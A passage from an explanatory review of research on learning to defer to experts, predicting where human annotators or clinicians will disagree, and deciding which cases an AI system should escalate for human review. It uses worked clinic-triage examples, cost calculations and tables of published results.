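3. One network learns how many people to ask about an image, from none to three, and another merges their answers with the classifier's. The loss penalises differences from the consensus label and adds a charge for each person asked.

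The people LECOMH asks contribute to a joint answer instead of deciding the case, so LECOMH is not a pure deferral system. It also chooses these people at random, which assumes they are about equally good.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. LECOMH and the deferral system, which uses the one-vs-all loss, let the classifier label half of the images on its own.

| | Photographs | Photographs, half of labels wrong | Colon tissue | Chest X-rays |
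|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 97.39 | 95.90 | 82.44 | 86.65 |
| One person | 95.10 | 49.30 | 92.47 | 88.23 |
| Majority vote of three | 97.48 | 62.55 | 99.58 | 94.13 |
| One-vs-all deferral | 97.02 | 74.11 | 91.12 | 90.06 |
| LECOMH | 98.77 | 96.05 | 99.58 | 94.63 |

The photographs come from CIFAR-10, where the correct class is known. LECOMH beat both the classifier and the majority vote there, so it did recover some of the truth that the labels had obscured. In the second column, simulated labellers were wrong about half the time, yet CROWDLAB's consensus labels were 98% accurate on the training images, compared with 69% for a majority vote. This is possible because most photographs of cats look alike, so the classifier can learn what they have in common and correct labels that don't fit.

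The colon-tissue column cannot show this, because the test label for those images, which come from the Chaoyang collection, is the majority vote of the same three pathologists LECOMH can consult. LECOMH exactly ties with that vote, and no system could have beaten it by a meaningful margin. The result does show that LECOMH can reproduce the panel's vote while leaving half of the images to the classifier, which would save the pathologists a good deal of work.

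The chest X-ray result is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues say that the test labels here also came from a majority vote, but the majority vote of the three readers matches those labels only 94.13% of the time, so the labels must have come partly from another source.

The pathologists' accuracy figures may be circular in the same way. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the successor to LECOMH, reports accuracies of 91%, 88% and 99% for the three pathologists. If the standard is again their own majority vote, the 99% means only that the other two almost never outvoted the third, as with clinician A in the table of 14 messages.

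The successor learns which expert to consult, which removes the assumption that all are equally good. But it still trains on CROWDLAB labels "as the ground truth" and discards those that score 0.5 or less. *L2CU* (2026), which builds profiles of labellers so that a system can work with new people, also trains towards a consensus label. Discarding low-scoring cases suits a task where most of them are mislabelled photographs. In a clinic, they are likely to include many of the messages that divided the panel, and the system would learn nothing from them about when to defer.

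### Missing opinions with known answers

*Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) addresses training data in which some of the experts' answers are missing. It assumes that every training case has a correct label, so it does not address learning from expert opinions alone.

Their method alternates between two steps, as Dawid and Skene's does, but it uses known true answers instead of inferring them from the experts' answers. One step estimates the experts' missing answers and the best choice of expert for each case. The other updates the classifier, a model of each expert, and the rule that chooses between the classifier and the experts.

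Nguyen and colleagues removed experts' answers at random and measured accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage. The simplest alternative ignores an expert when their answer is missing. Two others, MixMatch and FixMatch, first train a model to fill in the missing answers. The table shows results in per cent with 70% of the answers missing, and includes only the better of MixMatch and FixMatch.

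| Data | No answers missing | Ignore the gaps | Fill the gaps first | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two simulated experts | 75.38 | 67.68 | 66.52 | 71.19 |
| Colon tissue, two pathologists | 89.49 | 87.09 | 87.11 | 88.41 |
| MiceBone, eight labellers | 79.58 | 81.31 | 82.55 | 83.10 |

Their method lost the least on the first two datasets. On MiceBone, every method did better with most of the answers missing than with all of them present. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to labellers whose accuracy differed between the training and test images, which led systems trained on complete data to rely on the wrong person.

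They can also limit each expert's workload. When the classifier decided a quarter of the colon-tissue images, the unrestricted system sent 46% of all images to a pathologist who was 99% accurate. Spreading the work evenly reduced that pathologist's share to 26% and lowered overall accuracy from 97.4% to 96.4%. They argue that this loss is acceptable because an overworked expert may become less accurate.

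None of this helps a clinic whose labels are in dispute. But if the clinic can first settle what the right answers are, it doesn't need to ask every clinician about every message.

### Inferring agreement from one decision per case

Many organisations have years of expert decisions on file but only one for each case. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, studied a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call workers decide which reports warrant an investigation, with help from algorithms that predict whether the authorities will later remove the child from the home. Removal is only a stand-in for danger. Some children at serious risk need help that keeps the family together, and a model trained on removals will underestimate their risk. The record is also incomplete, since reports that nobody investigates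 rarely lead to an observed outcome.

De-Arteaga and colleagues use the workers' decisions to fill this gap. They first train a model to predict what a worker would decide. Then they apply influence functions, which estimate how much each training case contributed to a given prediction. If the model confidently predicts "investigate" and that prediction draws on the past decisions of many workers, the researchers infer that the workers would agree. They don't infer agreement if the prediction depends on only one or two workers. The final model learns from the workers' decisions where the researchers infer agreement and from the observed outcome everywhere else. The researchers also suggest versions that use the inferred agreement to decide when to defer.

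De-Arteaga and colleagues found cases that the workers treated as high risk but a model trained on removals did not, and their method significantly improved precision on those cases. They acknowledge that this comparison takes the workers' view of the risk as a guide to the real risk. Their method assumes that consistent decisions are correct, but they point out that shared prejudice or a shared false belief would also make decisions consistent. The data alone cannot show which explanation is right. They propose checking whether the inferred decisions fall more heavily on some demographic groups. A difference would be a reason for suspicion but not proof, since real risk may also differ between groups.

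The objection is strongest where the outcome is missing. If every worker dismissed a certain kind of report, nobody would investigate it or discover any harm, and the model would learn to predict with confidence that such reports are safe. The method also helps least with disputed cases. It ignores the experts' opinions wherever they seem to disagree and relies on the outcome instead, but for the clinic's message there may be no outcome that anyone trusts.

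### What each method can recover

| Method | What it uses as the truth | Condition for recovering the real answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The panel's vote | Most experts are right, case by case |
| Dawid and Skene | An estimate from all the votes | Experts are mostly right and make independent mistakes |
| Guan and colleagues | A weighted combination of modelled experts | The weights favour the experts who are right |
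| Keswani and colleagues | The system's own combined decision | Accurate experts start with most of the weight |
| LECOMH | A consensus of people and classifier | Wrong labels are scattered, and similar cases share an answer |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Correct labels | The labels are already correct |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Experts where they seem to agree, outcomes elsewhere | Agreement means correctness |

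Dawid and Skene's model, Keswani and colleagues' pipeline and LECOMH can all find the correct answer even when most individual labels get it wrong or obscure it, provided that their conditions hold. But votes alone can't confirm those conditions. The votes on the veiled messages would look the same if A, B and C were right and D and E were too easily alarmed. Only evidence from outside the panel, such as a later outcome or a phone call to the patient, could distinguish the two possibilities. Without it, a system trained by any of these methods may still be useful, but we can safely say only that it has learned the panel's opinion.

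Some messages have no hidden correct answer to recover, because the clinicians agree about the danger and differ only in how much risk they will tolerate. Dawid and Skene's model would still give D and E error rates, but those rates would measure how far their threshold is from the majority's.

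## Can a system predict which cases experts will dispute?

A panel's votes show which messages the clinicians disagreed about, though not which clinicians are right. A clinic can't ask five clinicians to read every new message, so it would help to predict which ones they would disagree about. The system could then collect more opinions on those messages or defer them to someone with more time.

### Two ways to predict a dispute

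*Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of finding patients who would benefit from a second doctor's opinion. One is to train a classifier on the doctors' vote shares and calculate the likely disagreement from its output. The other, direct uncertainty prediction, is to train a model to predict the amount of disagreement itself.

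Both need a measure of disagreement. Raghu and colleagues mainly use the chance that two randomly drawn experts give different labels, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared vote shares. If 60% of a profession would give a case one label and 40% another, this chance is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48.

Estimating disagreement from a classifier's probabilities goes wrong when experts have information that the classifier lacks. Suppose many patients send the clinic the same short message, asking for a call. Half of them have a recent overdose on their record, and the other half have only ever asked about prescriptions. Clinicians who see the record all call the first half urgent and the second half not urgent, so they never disagree. A classifier given only the message assigns "urgent" a probability of 0.5. The predicted disagreement is then 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.5, the highest possible value with two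 categories. A model trained directly on disagreement correctly predicts 0, because the clinicians were unanimous on every such message in its training data.

The general argument has the same form. Let *U* be the formula for disagreement, *p* the vote shares given everything the experts see, and *x* what the model sees.

- Direct prediction estimates the average of *U*(*p*) over all cases that look like *x*.
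- The classifier route first averages *p* over those cases, then applies *U* to the result.

*U* is concave, which means a mixture of two sets of vote shares has at least as much disagreement as the two sets have on average. By Jensen's inequality, the classifier route therefore never gives the lower figure, and it overestimates disagreement whenever the hidden information affects the votes. For this *U*, it overestimates by the variance of the vote shares among cases that look alike, summed over the categories. In the example, each share is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so its variance is 0.25, and the sum over the two categories is 0.5, which is the whole error.

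The excess is largest where the record matters most, so the request for a call would go to the top of the list of disputed messages. That message needs a person because the system can't see the record, but one clinician is enough. If the excess were the same for every message, the messages would stay in the same order and the clinic could ignore it.

### The test on eye images

Raghu and colleagues tried both methods on photographs of the retina that doctors had graded for diabetic retinopathy on a five-step scale. Each image typically had one to three grades. On more than 20% of the images, the doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed to see a specialist.

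They measured success by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen disputed case scores higher than a randomly chosen undisputed one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose two disputed messages score 0.9 and 0.4, and three undisputed ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a disputed message with an undisputed one, and the disputed message scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

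| What the score had to predict | Best classifier | Best direct model |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors gave different grades | 0.766 | 0.781 |
| Doctors' grades were far apart | 0.706 | 0.748 |
| The majority grade differed from the adjudicated grade | 0.790 | 0.810 |
| The majority and the adjudicated grade differed on whether to refer | 0.855 | 0.862 |

The last two rows come from a separate set of images, each graded by specialists, typically more than ten. Three doctors had also settled on a diagnosis for each image by discussion. This test is more useful for a clinic because it measures how well a system predicts where a more careful diagnosis would differ from the usual one, although the three doctors could all be mistaken.

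Raghu and colleagues also ranked these images by how far the individual grades were from the adjudicated grade. The direct models reproduced this ranking about as well as five doctors' grades would have, and the classifiers about as well as four doctors' grades. Either method can therefore replace several opinions when the aim is only to find the difficult images.

Hidden information can't fully explain the direct models' advantage. They also did better on artificially blurred photographs with simulated labels, where the labellers had no information that the model lacked. Their AUROC was 0.880 against 0.758 on one set and 0.853 against 0.791 on another. On the eye images, the best direct models were small networks that took the classifier's internal features as input. When they were given only its final scores, their AUROC fell from 0.781 to 0.759. The internal features evidently contained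 signs of difficulty that were lost in the final scores.

### Disagreement about text

The advantage of direct prediction mostly disappears in Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*. They used three collections of online comments that people had rated for offensiveness, hatefulness or toxicity on three- or five-point scales. One model predicted the variance of the ratings directly, and others predicted the whole distribution, from which they calculated the variance. Predicted and actual variance had a correlation of 0.39 for both methods on offensiveness and 0.31 for both on toxicity. On hatefulness, the correlation was 0.42 for the direct model and 0.45 for the best alternative. The annotators probably saw little beyond the text that the model saw. If so, Jensen's inequality gives no reason to expect a large gap between the methods.

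Variance doesn't separate a panel with opposed views from one whose ratings are merely scattered. Zhang and Çöltekin therefore define an Opposition Index from the shares of low, middle and high ratings:

Index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

If three clinicians rate a message 0 for urgency and two rate it 2, the index is 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. If one rates it 0, three rate it 1 and one rates it 2, the index is 2 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16. The models could distinguish comments with no opposition from those with some, but they underestimated disagreement most where the true index was near 1, predicting only about 0.4. This may be because such comments are rare in the training data, because a few careless ratings can produce a high index by accident, or because the opposition comes from the annotators' politics or experience, which can't be seen in the comment's text.

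Disagreements can be even harder to predict in medical text. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which physicians had judged whether a chatbot's reply met a stated criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. A model that used simple features, such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion, predicted these disagreements with an AUROC of 0.58. A model that used a numerical representation of the full text scored 0.485, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

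Disagreement may be hard to predict partly because only two physicians judged 94% of these cases, and two votes are a poor measure of how physicians in general would divide. Suppose physicians would split 60 to 40 on half of all cases and 90 to 10 on the other half. Two random physicians would disagree on 48% of the first kind and 18% of the second. A system that identified the kind of case perfectly would still reach an AUROC of only 0.67 at predicting whether those two physicians disagreed. A low score against two votes therefore doesn't prove that disagreement is unpredictable. A clinic that wants to train such a system would do better to collect five labels on some messages than two labels on many.

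### Does reasoning help language models?

A developer can ask a language model how people would divide on a case without collecting panel data. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave models the original annotators' guidelines and asked what share of people would apply a label. The five tasks covered hate speech, three groups of emotions, and preferences between chatbot replies. They compared ordinary chat models with DeepSeek-R1 models, which developers had trained to reason at length by rewarding correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics.

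Reasoning training made models worse at predicting how people's votes would split on the items they disagreed about most. When the minority had between a third and half of the votes, reasoning-trained models came closer to the real split than their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of matched comparisons. On randomly chosen items, the results were mixed. Longer reasoning rarely improved the predictions.

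Ordinary chat models improved when Ni and colleagues told them to work step by step, so reasoning itself was probably not the problem. On the most disputed items, this brought their predictions closer to the real split in 70% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues also read 40 cases in which a reasoning-trained model and an ordinary one gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning-trained model's answer focused on the guidelines and was based on the assumption that everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model's answer covered how people from different backgrounds might react. Training on problems with one right answer may encourage that assumption. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may behave differently.

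Small models trained on thousands of human labels predicted the variance better than any of the language models on four of the five tasks. For hate speech, the best correlations were 0.55 for a small model and 0.46 for a language model. On the fifth task, preferences between chatbot replies, the small models' correlations were close to zero and the best language model's was 0.23.

A developer also has to ask about disagreement explicitly, because a model's confidence in its own answer is a poor predictor of it. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared six models' stated confidence with the spread of five people's politeness ratings and found correlations no stronger than 0.14. Riedler and colleagues found that the uncertainty of models that read both text and images only weakly tracked people's uncertainty. *Two Uncertainties Are Not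 One* (Yadav, 2026) found that one moderation model's confidence identified disputed comments no better than chance.

### Five perspectives and four states

In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) deliberately created disagreement and studied its form. They prompted one language model, GPT-5.4-Nano, to judge each comment from five perspectives: preventing harm, cultural context, community norms, free expression and the law. For each perspective, the model independently decided whether to keep or remove the comment and wrote a justification.

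Wawer and Chudziak's method, Reasoning Trace Divergence Analysis, sorts each comment by whether its five decisions agree and whether their justifications are similar. The decisions agree if at least four are the same. To compare the justifications, another model turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the method averages the similarity of all ten pairs. The justifications count as similar if the average is at least 0.72, a threshold Wawer and Chudziak chose using 200 separate comments.

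They tested the method on 1,000 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech collection, which keeps every annotator's rating. They measured human disagreement as the standard deviation of those ratings, rescaled from 0 to 1. The last column of the table gives the routing rules they had proposed in June in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026).

| State | Justifications | Decisions | Comments | Mean human disagreement | Proposed action |
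|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergent agreement | Different | Agree | 197 | 0.34 | Decide automatically and keep the different explanations |
| Convergent agreement | Similar | Agree | 41 | 0.59 | Decide automatically |
| Divergent disagreement | Different | Disagree | 635 | 0.73 | Seek more context |
| Convergent disagreement | Similar | Disagree | 127 | 0.81 | Escalate to a person |

The rules are defaults. If the risk is high or the law requires human review, the system sends a comment to a person, whatever the comment's state. If the risk is low and human review is expensive, the system itself decides even a case of convergent disagreement.

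To calculate the AUROC, Wawer and Chudziak classed the quarter of comments with the most human disagreement as highly disputed. The next table compares the four states with six other signals. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged comments that are highly disputed, and recall, the share of highly disputed comments that the method flags.

| Signal | Correlation with human disagreement | AUROC | F1 |
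|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Difference between the justifications | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| How evenly the five decisions split | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| One perspective's stated confidence | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| One perspective's consistency over ten attempts | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Variety of meanings in ten answers | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Classifier trained on 200 comments with known human disagreement | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

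The four states did better than every signal that needs no human labels, and about as well as the trained classifier. The margin is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.41 (0.36 to 0.46) includes the 0.38 for differences between justifications alone. Both signals scored the same comments, so a paired test could show whether the gap is real, but Wawer and Chudziak don't report one. The F1 advantage did recur with two other language models. It disappeared when all five prompts were identical, so it depends on the different perspectives, not just on asking five times.

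Most of the difference in mean human disagreement between the states depends on whether the decisions agree. Among comments with different justifications, mean human disagreement is 0.39 higher when the decisions disagree. Among the 762 comments where the decisions disagree, it is only 0.08 higher when the justifications are similar.

The results for justifications are also puzzling. People disagreed more about comments with similar justifications, whether or not the decisions agreed. Yet in the second table, people disagreed more when the justifications differed more. Both can be true only if there is a strong opposite trend within the groups, which Wawer and Chudziak don't discuss.

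Wawer and Chudziak treat convergent agreement as the easiest case for automation, but people disagreed far more about comments in this group than about those in divergent agreement. The June test showed the same pattern, with means of 0.64 and 0.35. The exact figures are uncertain because the group had only 24 comments in June and 41 in the later test, but neither test supports giving these comments the least scrutiny.

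### Do similar reasons and different conclusions reveal a conflict of values?

Wawer and Chudziak theorize that perspectives in convergent disagreement share an interpretation of a comment and differ only in their values. In one passage they call this state "the signature of irreducible value pluralism", but they conclude only that it is associated with human disagreement. They say their method can't determine why people disagree.

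The caution is justified, partly because the prompts themselves create the conflict. A model told to protect free expression and a model told to prevent harm are likely to list the same features of a comment and reach opposite decisions. The decision then depends on which value comes first, but the human annotators may have disagreed for a different reason. Prompts that imitate real people may have a much weaker effect. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model imitate particular experts by giving it their writing and dissertations. The imitations varied little, and models from different companies disagreed much more.

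A difficult text can also produce the split without any conflict of values. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that rewording a prompt generally changes models' answers most on texts that people also find hard to classify. In Wawer and Chudziak's example, a comment says that unnamed people have lost touch with reality and are destroying what "we" built. The perspectives noticed the same features but disagreed about whether to remove the comment, and human disagreement was 0.82. The annotators may have weighed political speech against harm differently, or they may have imagined different targets, because the comment doesn't say who "these people" are.

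Vague categories also explain some disagreement. *CheXthought* (2026), a large collection of chest X-ray readings, has a kappa of 0.92 for a collapsed lung but only 0.23 for "Pleural Other", a catch-all label for several changes in the lining of the lungs. Readers tended to name the particular change instead of using this label. Two radiologists could therefore describe the same thickening in nearly the same words and still record different labels. By Wawer and Chudziak's tests this would look like convergent disagreement, but a clearer definition would resolve it.

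Missing information is an especially plausible cause of disagreement. In the HealthBench data, a separate group of physicians had sorted the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Borgohain and Mariathas found disagreement on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the only uncertainty was an open medical question and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. An open medical question isn't a conflict of values, and these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but the result is a reason not to assume that a split panel must be facing a deep question.

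Researchers could test this directly by showing annotators the missing context and asking them again. If the annotators still disagreed, researchers could separate their estimates of the harm from their tolerance of it, as the clinic could by asking its clinicians for probabilities. Until someone runs this test, convergent disagreement is a reason for a person to review a comment, and the reviewer should first check for missing context.

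### What a reviewer would catch

A correlation of 0.41 means that the signal accounts for about 17% of the variation in human disagreement. The June test used 600 comments, of which 200 counted as highly disputed. Flagging comments by their state caught 169 of the 200 (a recall of 0.845), but it flagged about 421 comments to do so (a precision of 0.401). A moderator would therefore still have to read 70% of the comments. Reading 421 comments at random would turn up about 140 highly disputed ones, 29 fewer than the method found.

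The June escalation rule is much narrower. Only 76 comments were in convergent disagreement, so sending just those to a person would catch at most 76 of the 200.

Most clinics could afford to review only a small share of their messages. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages, of which 250 would divide its clinicians, and has a score with an AUROC of 0.72. Suppose also that the scores of disputed and undisputed messages follow two bell curves of equal width. If the clinic reviews the messages with the highest scores, it can expect these results:

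| Messages reviewed | Disputed messages caught | Disputed messages missed | Caught by reviewing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57 | 193 | 25 |
| 200 | 98 | 152 | 50 |
| 500 | 184 | 66 | 125 |
| 732 | 225 | 25 | 183 |

If the clinic can review 200 messages, the score nearly doubles the number of disputed ones it finds. That is a good result if the clinic already has the reviewers and only has to choose what they read. But the 800 messages they didn't read would still include 152 disputed ones, a rate of 19%, compared with 25% among all messages. To catch 90% of the disputed messages, the reviewers would have to read almost three quarters of all messages.

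The yield falls further when disputes are rare. If only 50 of the 1,000 messages would divide the clinicians, the 100 highest-scoring messages would include about 15 of them.

A low score is therefore weak evidence that clinicians would agree. To check how many disputed messages it is missing, the clinic could use part of its budget to have several clinicians independently label a random sample of low-scoring messages.

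## Are the disputed cases the ones worth escalating?

A clinic that could predict every dispute would still have to decide whether to spend its reviewers' time on them. Jafari and colleagues argue that the cases experts disagree on most are the ones that most need human oversight, and that strong disagreement should make a system either act more cautiously or call in a person. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) describes a tool that works this way. A model predicts how much annotators would disagree about a comment, and moderators set the level of disagreement that triggers a review.

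Jafari and colleagues also object to settling disputes by averaging. If psychiatrist A gives a reply a 4 and psychiatrist C gives it a 2, the average is 3, a score that neither would defend. They call averaging a policy choice because it determines which mistakes a system makes and which patients bear the risk. A majority vote does the same. A clinic that trains a classifier on three-to-two votes adopts the majority's tolerance of risk, even if nobody at the clinic has considered whether that tolerance is right. Sending messages with split votes to a person would at least bring the question to someone's attention.

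Split votes can also support the opposite conclusion. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, argue that when annotators divide six to four over a comment, either label is defensible, so a mistake matters less. They weight each mistake by the absolute value of log((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1)). On this scale, a mistake on a message that all five clinicians call urgent counts about six times as much as a mistake on one that splits them three to two. One classifier of toxic comments had an error rate of 5.3% but a weighted error rate of 1.8%, because most of its mistakes were on comments that divided the annotators.

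Neither inference is safe, because votes don't measure how much harm a wrong label would do. Five clinicians might split over whether a patient is hinting at suicide or over whether a repeat prescription can wait until Friday, but a mistake in the first case could do far more harm. Kang and Mussmann also warn that "ambiguous" cases may be difficult because they affect groups with few members among the annotators. A developer deciding which cases to review has to consider the harm from mistakes separately from the level of disagreement.

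### What a review saves

Suppose we assign a loss of 5 to a missed harm, 1 to a wrongful removal and 0.5 to a review, as Yadav does for content moderation. Let *p* be the probability that a comment is harmful, and assume for now that a reviewer always decides correctly.

1. Leaving the comment up has an expected cost of 5*p*.
2. Removing it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*.
3. A system acting alone takes the cheaper action, so its expected cost is the smaller of 5*p* and 1 − *p*. This is the decision risk.
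4. A review saves the decision risk minus 0.5.

The last column of the table shows what a review would save if both kinds of mistake cost 3.

| *p* | Leave up | Remove | Decision risk | Saved by review | Saved if both mistakes cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.35 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 1/6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
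| 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.10 |

With unequal costs, review is worthwhile only when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.5. It reduces expected cost most at *p* = 1/6, where leaving and removing the comment have equal expected costs. At *p* = 0.5 it gives no reduction, because the system can remove the comment at an expected cost of 0.5. In that case the calculation supports the first of Jafari and colleagues' two remedies, more cautious behaviour, at least as much as the second.

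Applying the same costs to the clinic, with marking a message urgent in place of removing a comment, gives results that look odd. A review saves 0.3 when one clinician in five calls a message urgent (*p* = 0.2), but wastes 0.3 when four in five do (*p* = 0.8). Both panels split four to one, so any measure of disagreement would give the two messages the same priority. The original message, on which the clinicians split three to two, has a decision risk of 0.4, and the system should mark it urgent without a review.

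If both mistakes carry a loss of 3, the most disputed cases also have the highest expected loss without review. Review then lowers the expected loss when *p* is between 1/6 and 5/6, and lowers it most at 0.5. This is Chow's rule again, with a confidence threshold of 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the same formula for language models that can hand a task back to a person. Disagreement is therefore a good guide to which cases need review when the two kinds of mistake are about equally bad, but it becomes a worse guide as their losses diverge, and in most high-stakes categories they differ considerably.

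### A test on 142,658 comments

Yadav compared the two goals, finding disputes and reducing cost, on 142,658 online comments from the Civil Comments collection, which records the fraction of raters who called each comment toxic. A cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text answered ten yes-or-no questions about each comment: whether it was toxic, whether it showed each of six kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults, and whether it was sarcastic, used coded language or targeted a person.

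Yadav took two signals from these answers, confidence and spread. Confidence depends on how far the model's answer to the main question is from 0.5. Spread is the average uncertainty of its answers about the six kinds of toxicity. Low confidence was no better than chance at finding the quarter of comments with the most disagreement, with an AUROC of 0.46, while spread reached 0.75. The model was often confident about sarcastic comments that divided the raters. It gave one of them a 96% chance of being toxic, although only 40% of raters had called it toxic.

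The ranking of the signals reversed when the goal was to reduce cost. Yadav used each signal to choose which comments to escalate, with costs of 5, 1 and 0.5, and measured the area under the cost-coverage curve, where lower is better.

| Comments escalated first | Area |
|---|---|
| The best possible choice, made with knowledge of the votes | 0.417 |
| Lowest confidence | 0.504 |
| Closest to the cost threshold of 1/6, after recalibration | 0.504 |
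| Highest decision risk, after recalibration | 0.505 |
| Largest spread | 0.542 |
| Random | 0.546 |
| Closest to 0.5, after recalibration | 0.554 |

Confidence achieves about a third of the possible improvement over random choice, though Yadav describes this result as close to the best possible. The spread achieves about 3%.

Confidence did better than the spread largely by accident. The model overestimated toxicity. When it gave a probability of 0.97, an average of only 49% of raters agreed. After Yadav recalibrated the probabilities to match the raters' votes, a raw 0.5 became 0.24, not far from the cost threshold of 1/6. The comments on which the model looked least certain therefore happened to be ones where leaving and removing had similar expected costs. Once the probabilities were calibrated, escalating the comments nearest 0.5 was worse than choosing at random. Yadav advises developers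 who have calibrated probabilities to rank cases directly by decision risk, since the coincidence could disappear with a different model or cost ratio.

Yadav also tried 15 combinations of costs. Confidence worked better than the spread in the 12 where a missed harm cost at least three times as much as a wrongful removal, and worse in the three where a missed harm cost only twice as much. This fits the calculation, in which disagreement becomes a better guide as the two costs get closer.

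The spread's success at finding disputes did not carry over to a second dataset, Measuring Hate Speech, where its AUROC on 7,599 comments was 0.52. Yadav's explanation is that the six questions match the kinds of toxicity people disagree about in Civil Comments, but not the reasons they disagree about hate speech. Confidence alone can sometimes identify disputes too. On a subset of 435 comments, the confidence of two specialised classifiers trained on Civil Comments identified them with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.77.

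How useful either signal is thus depends on the model and the data. The conflict between the two goals is more general because it follows from the formulas. Yadav calculates both disagreement and decision risk from the vote share, but disagreement peaks at a share of 0.5 and decision risk peaks at 1/6.

### When is another opinion worth asking for?

In practice, a review often supplies another opinion instead of a correct answer. That opinion is worth asking for only if some possible answer would change what the system does. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) define "boundary regret" as the loss from keeping the system's original action after hearing the answer. They prove that the value of consulting someone equals the average boundary regret over that person's possible answers.

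Suppose the clinic's system can ask a nurse about either of two messages, with the same costs as before. The system should mark a message urgent whenever the probability that it is urgent is above 1/6.

| | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "urgent" before asking | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| If the nurse says "urgent" | 0.80 (happens 60% of the time) | 0.68 (25%) |
| If the nurse says "not urgent" | 0.30 (40%) | 0.04 (75%) |
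| Best action before asking | Mark urgent | Mark urgent |
| Best action if the nurse says "not urgent" | Mark urgent | Leave in the queue |
| Value of asking | 0 | 0.57 |

The nurse's opinion is informative about the first message, but the system would mark it urgent whatever the nurse said. For the second message, an answer of "not urgent" would change the system's decision. After that answer, marking the message urgent would have an expected cost of 0.96, while leaving it would have an expected cost of 5 × 0.04 = 0.20, a difference of 0.76. The nurse would give that answer 75% of the time, so the consultation is worth 0.75 × 0.76 = 0.57, slightly more than its cost of 0.5.

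Shah and colleagues tested the idea with an AI model and five radiologists, who had read 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. They judged each radiologist against the majority vote of the other four, then looked at the 10% of cases where the radiologist's answer conflicted most with the AI's prediction. When missed diseases and false alarms counted equally, 11.2% of these answers had no estimated value for the decision. The share was 28.3% when a missed disease counted five times as much as a false alarm, and 97.4% when a false alarm counted five times as much as a missed disease.

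The last figure is the most striking, but it was calculated using the costs least like those of medical screening. At the clinic's own five-to-one ratio, most of the sharpest disagreements could still affect the decision. These disagreements were also between the AI and one radiologist, so they don't show how often a disagreement within a panel would affect the decision.

The study also suggests a simpler way to choose cases, which is to pick those closest to the cost threshold. At the five-to-one ratio, when there was time to review a tenth of the X-rays, this improved the average reward by 0.097. Choosing by the estimated value of the radiologist's answer improved it by 0.100, choosing the X-rays on which the AI was most uncertain by 0.077, and choosing at random by 0.053. A clinic with similar costs might lose little by ranking messages by their distance from the threshold, without modelling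 its nurses.

Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) ask the same question about parts of a case in *When Should Humans Step In?*. An AI scores a research paper on ten aspects, such as clarity and originality, and a rule chooses which aspects to ask a person about. In their simplest model, an aspect's priority is how much the human judgment varies in ways the AI's score can't predict, multiplied by how strongly that variation bears on the outcome. A large gap between the AI's score and the human's is not enough to make an aspect a priority, because if the AI always rates clarity too high by the same amount, a developer can subtract the excess without asking anyone.

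Tan and colleagues tried the rule on 3,408 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Asking humans about three aspects predicted the average reviewer score about as well as asking about all ten. With a budget of two aspects, choosing those with the largest predicted gap between AI and human judgments raised the average error by 0.08 to 0.14 points on a ten-point scale. The results are probably optimistic because the human judgments came from existing reviews, which a language model had converted into scores.

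The rule never chose ethics, which only 1.6% to 3.8% of the reviews discussed. A rule that selects for variation will miss a subject that rarely comes up, however important it is. Tan and colleagues recommend that the organisation decide in advance which aspects a person must always judge. Always having a person judge ethics added one question per paper and barely changed accuracy.

### Is a vote share a probability of harm?

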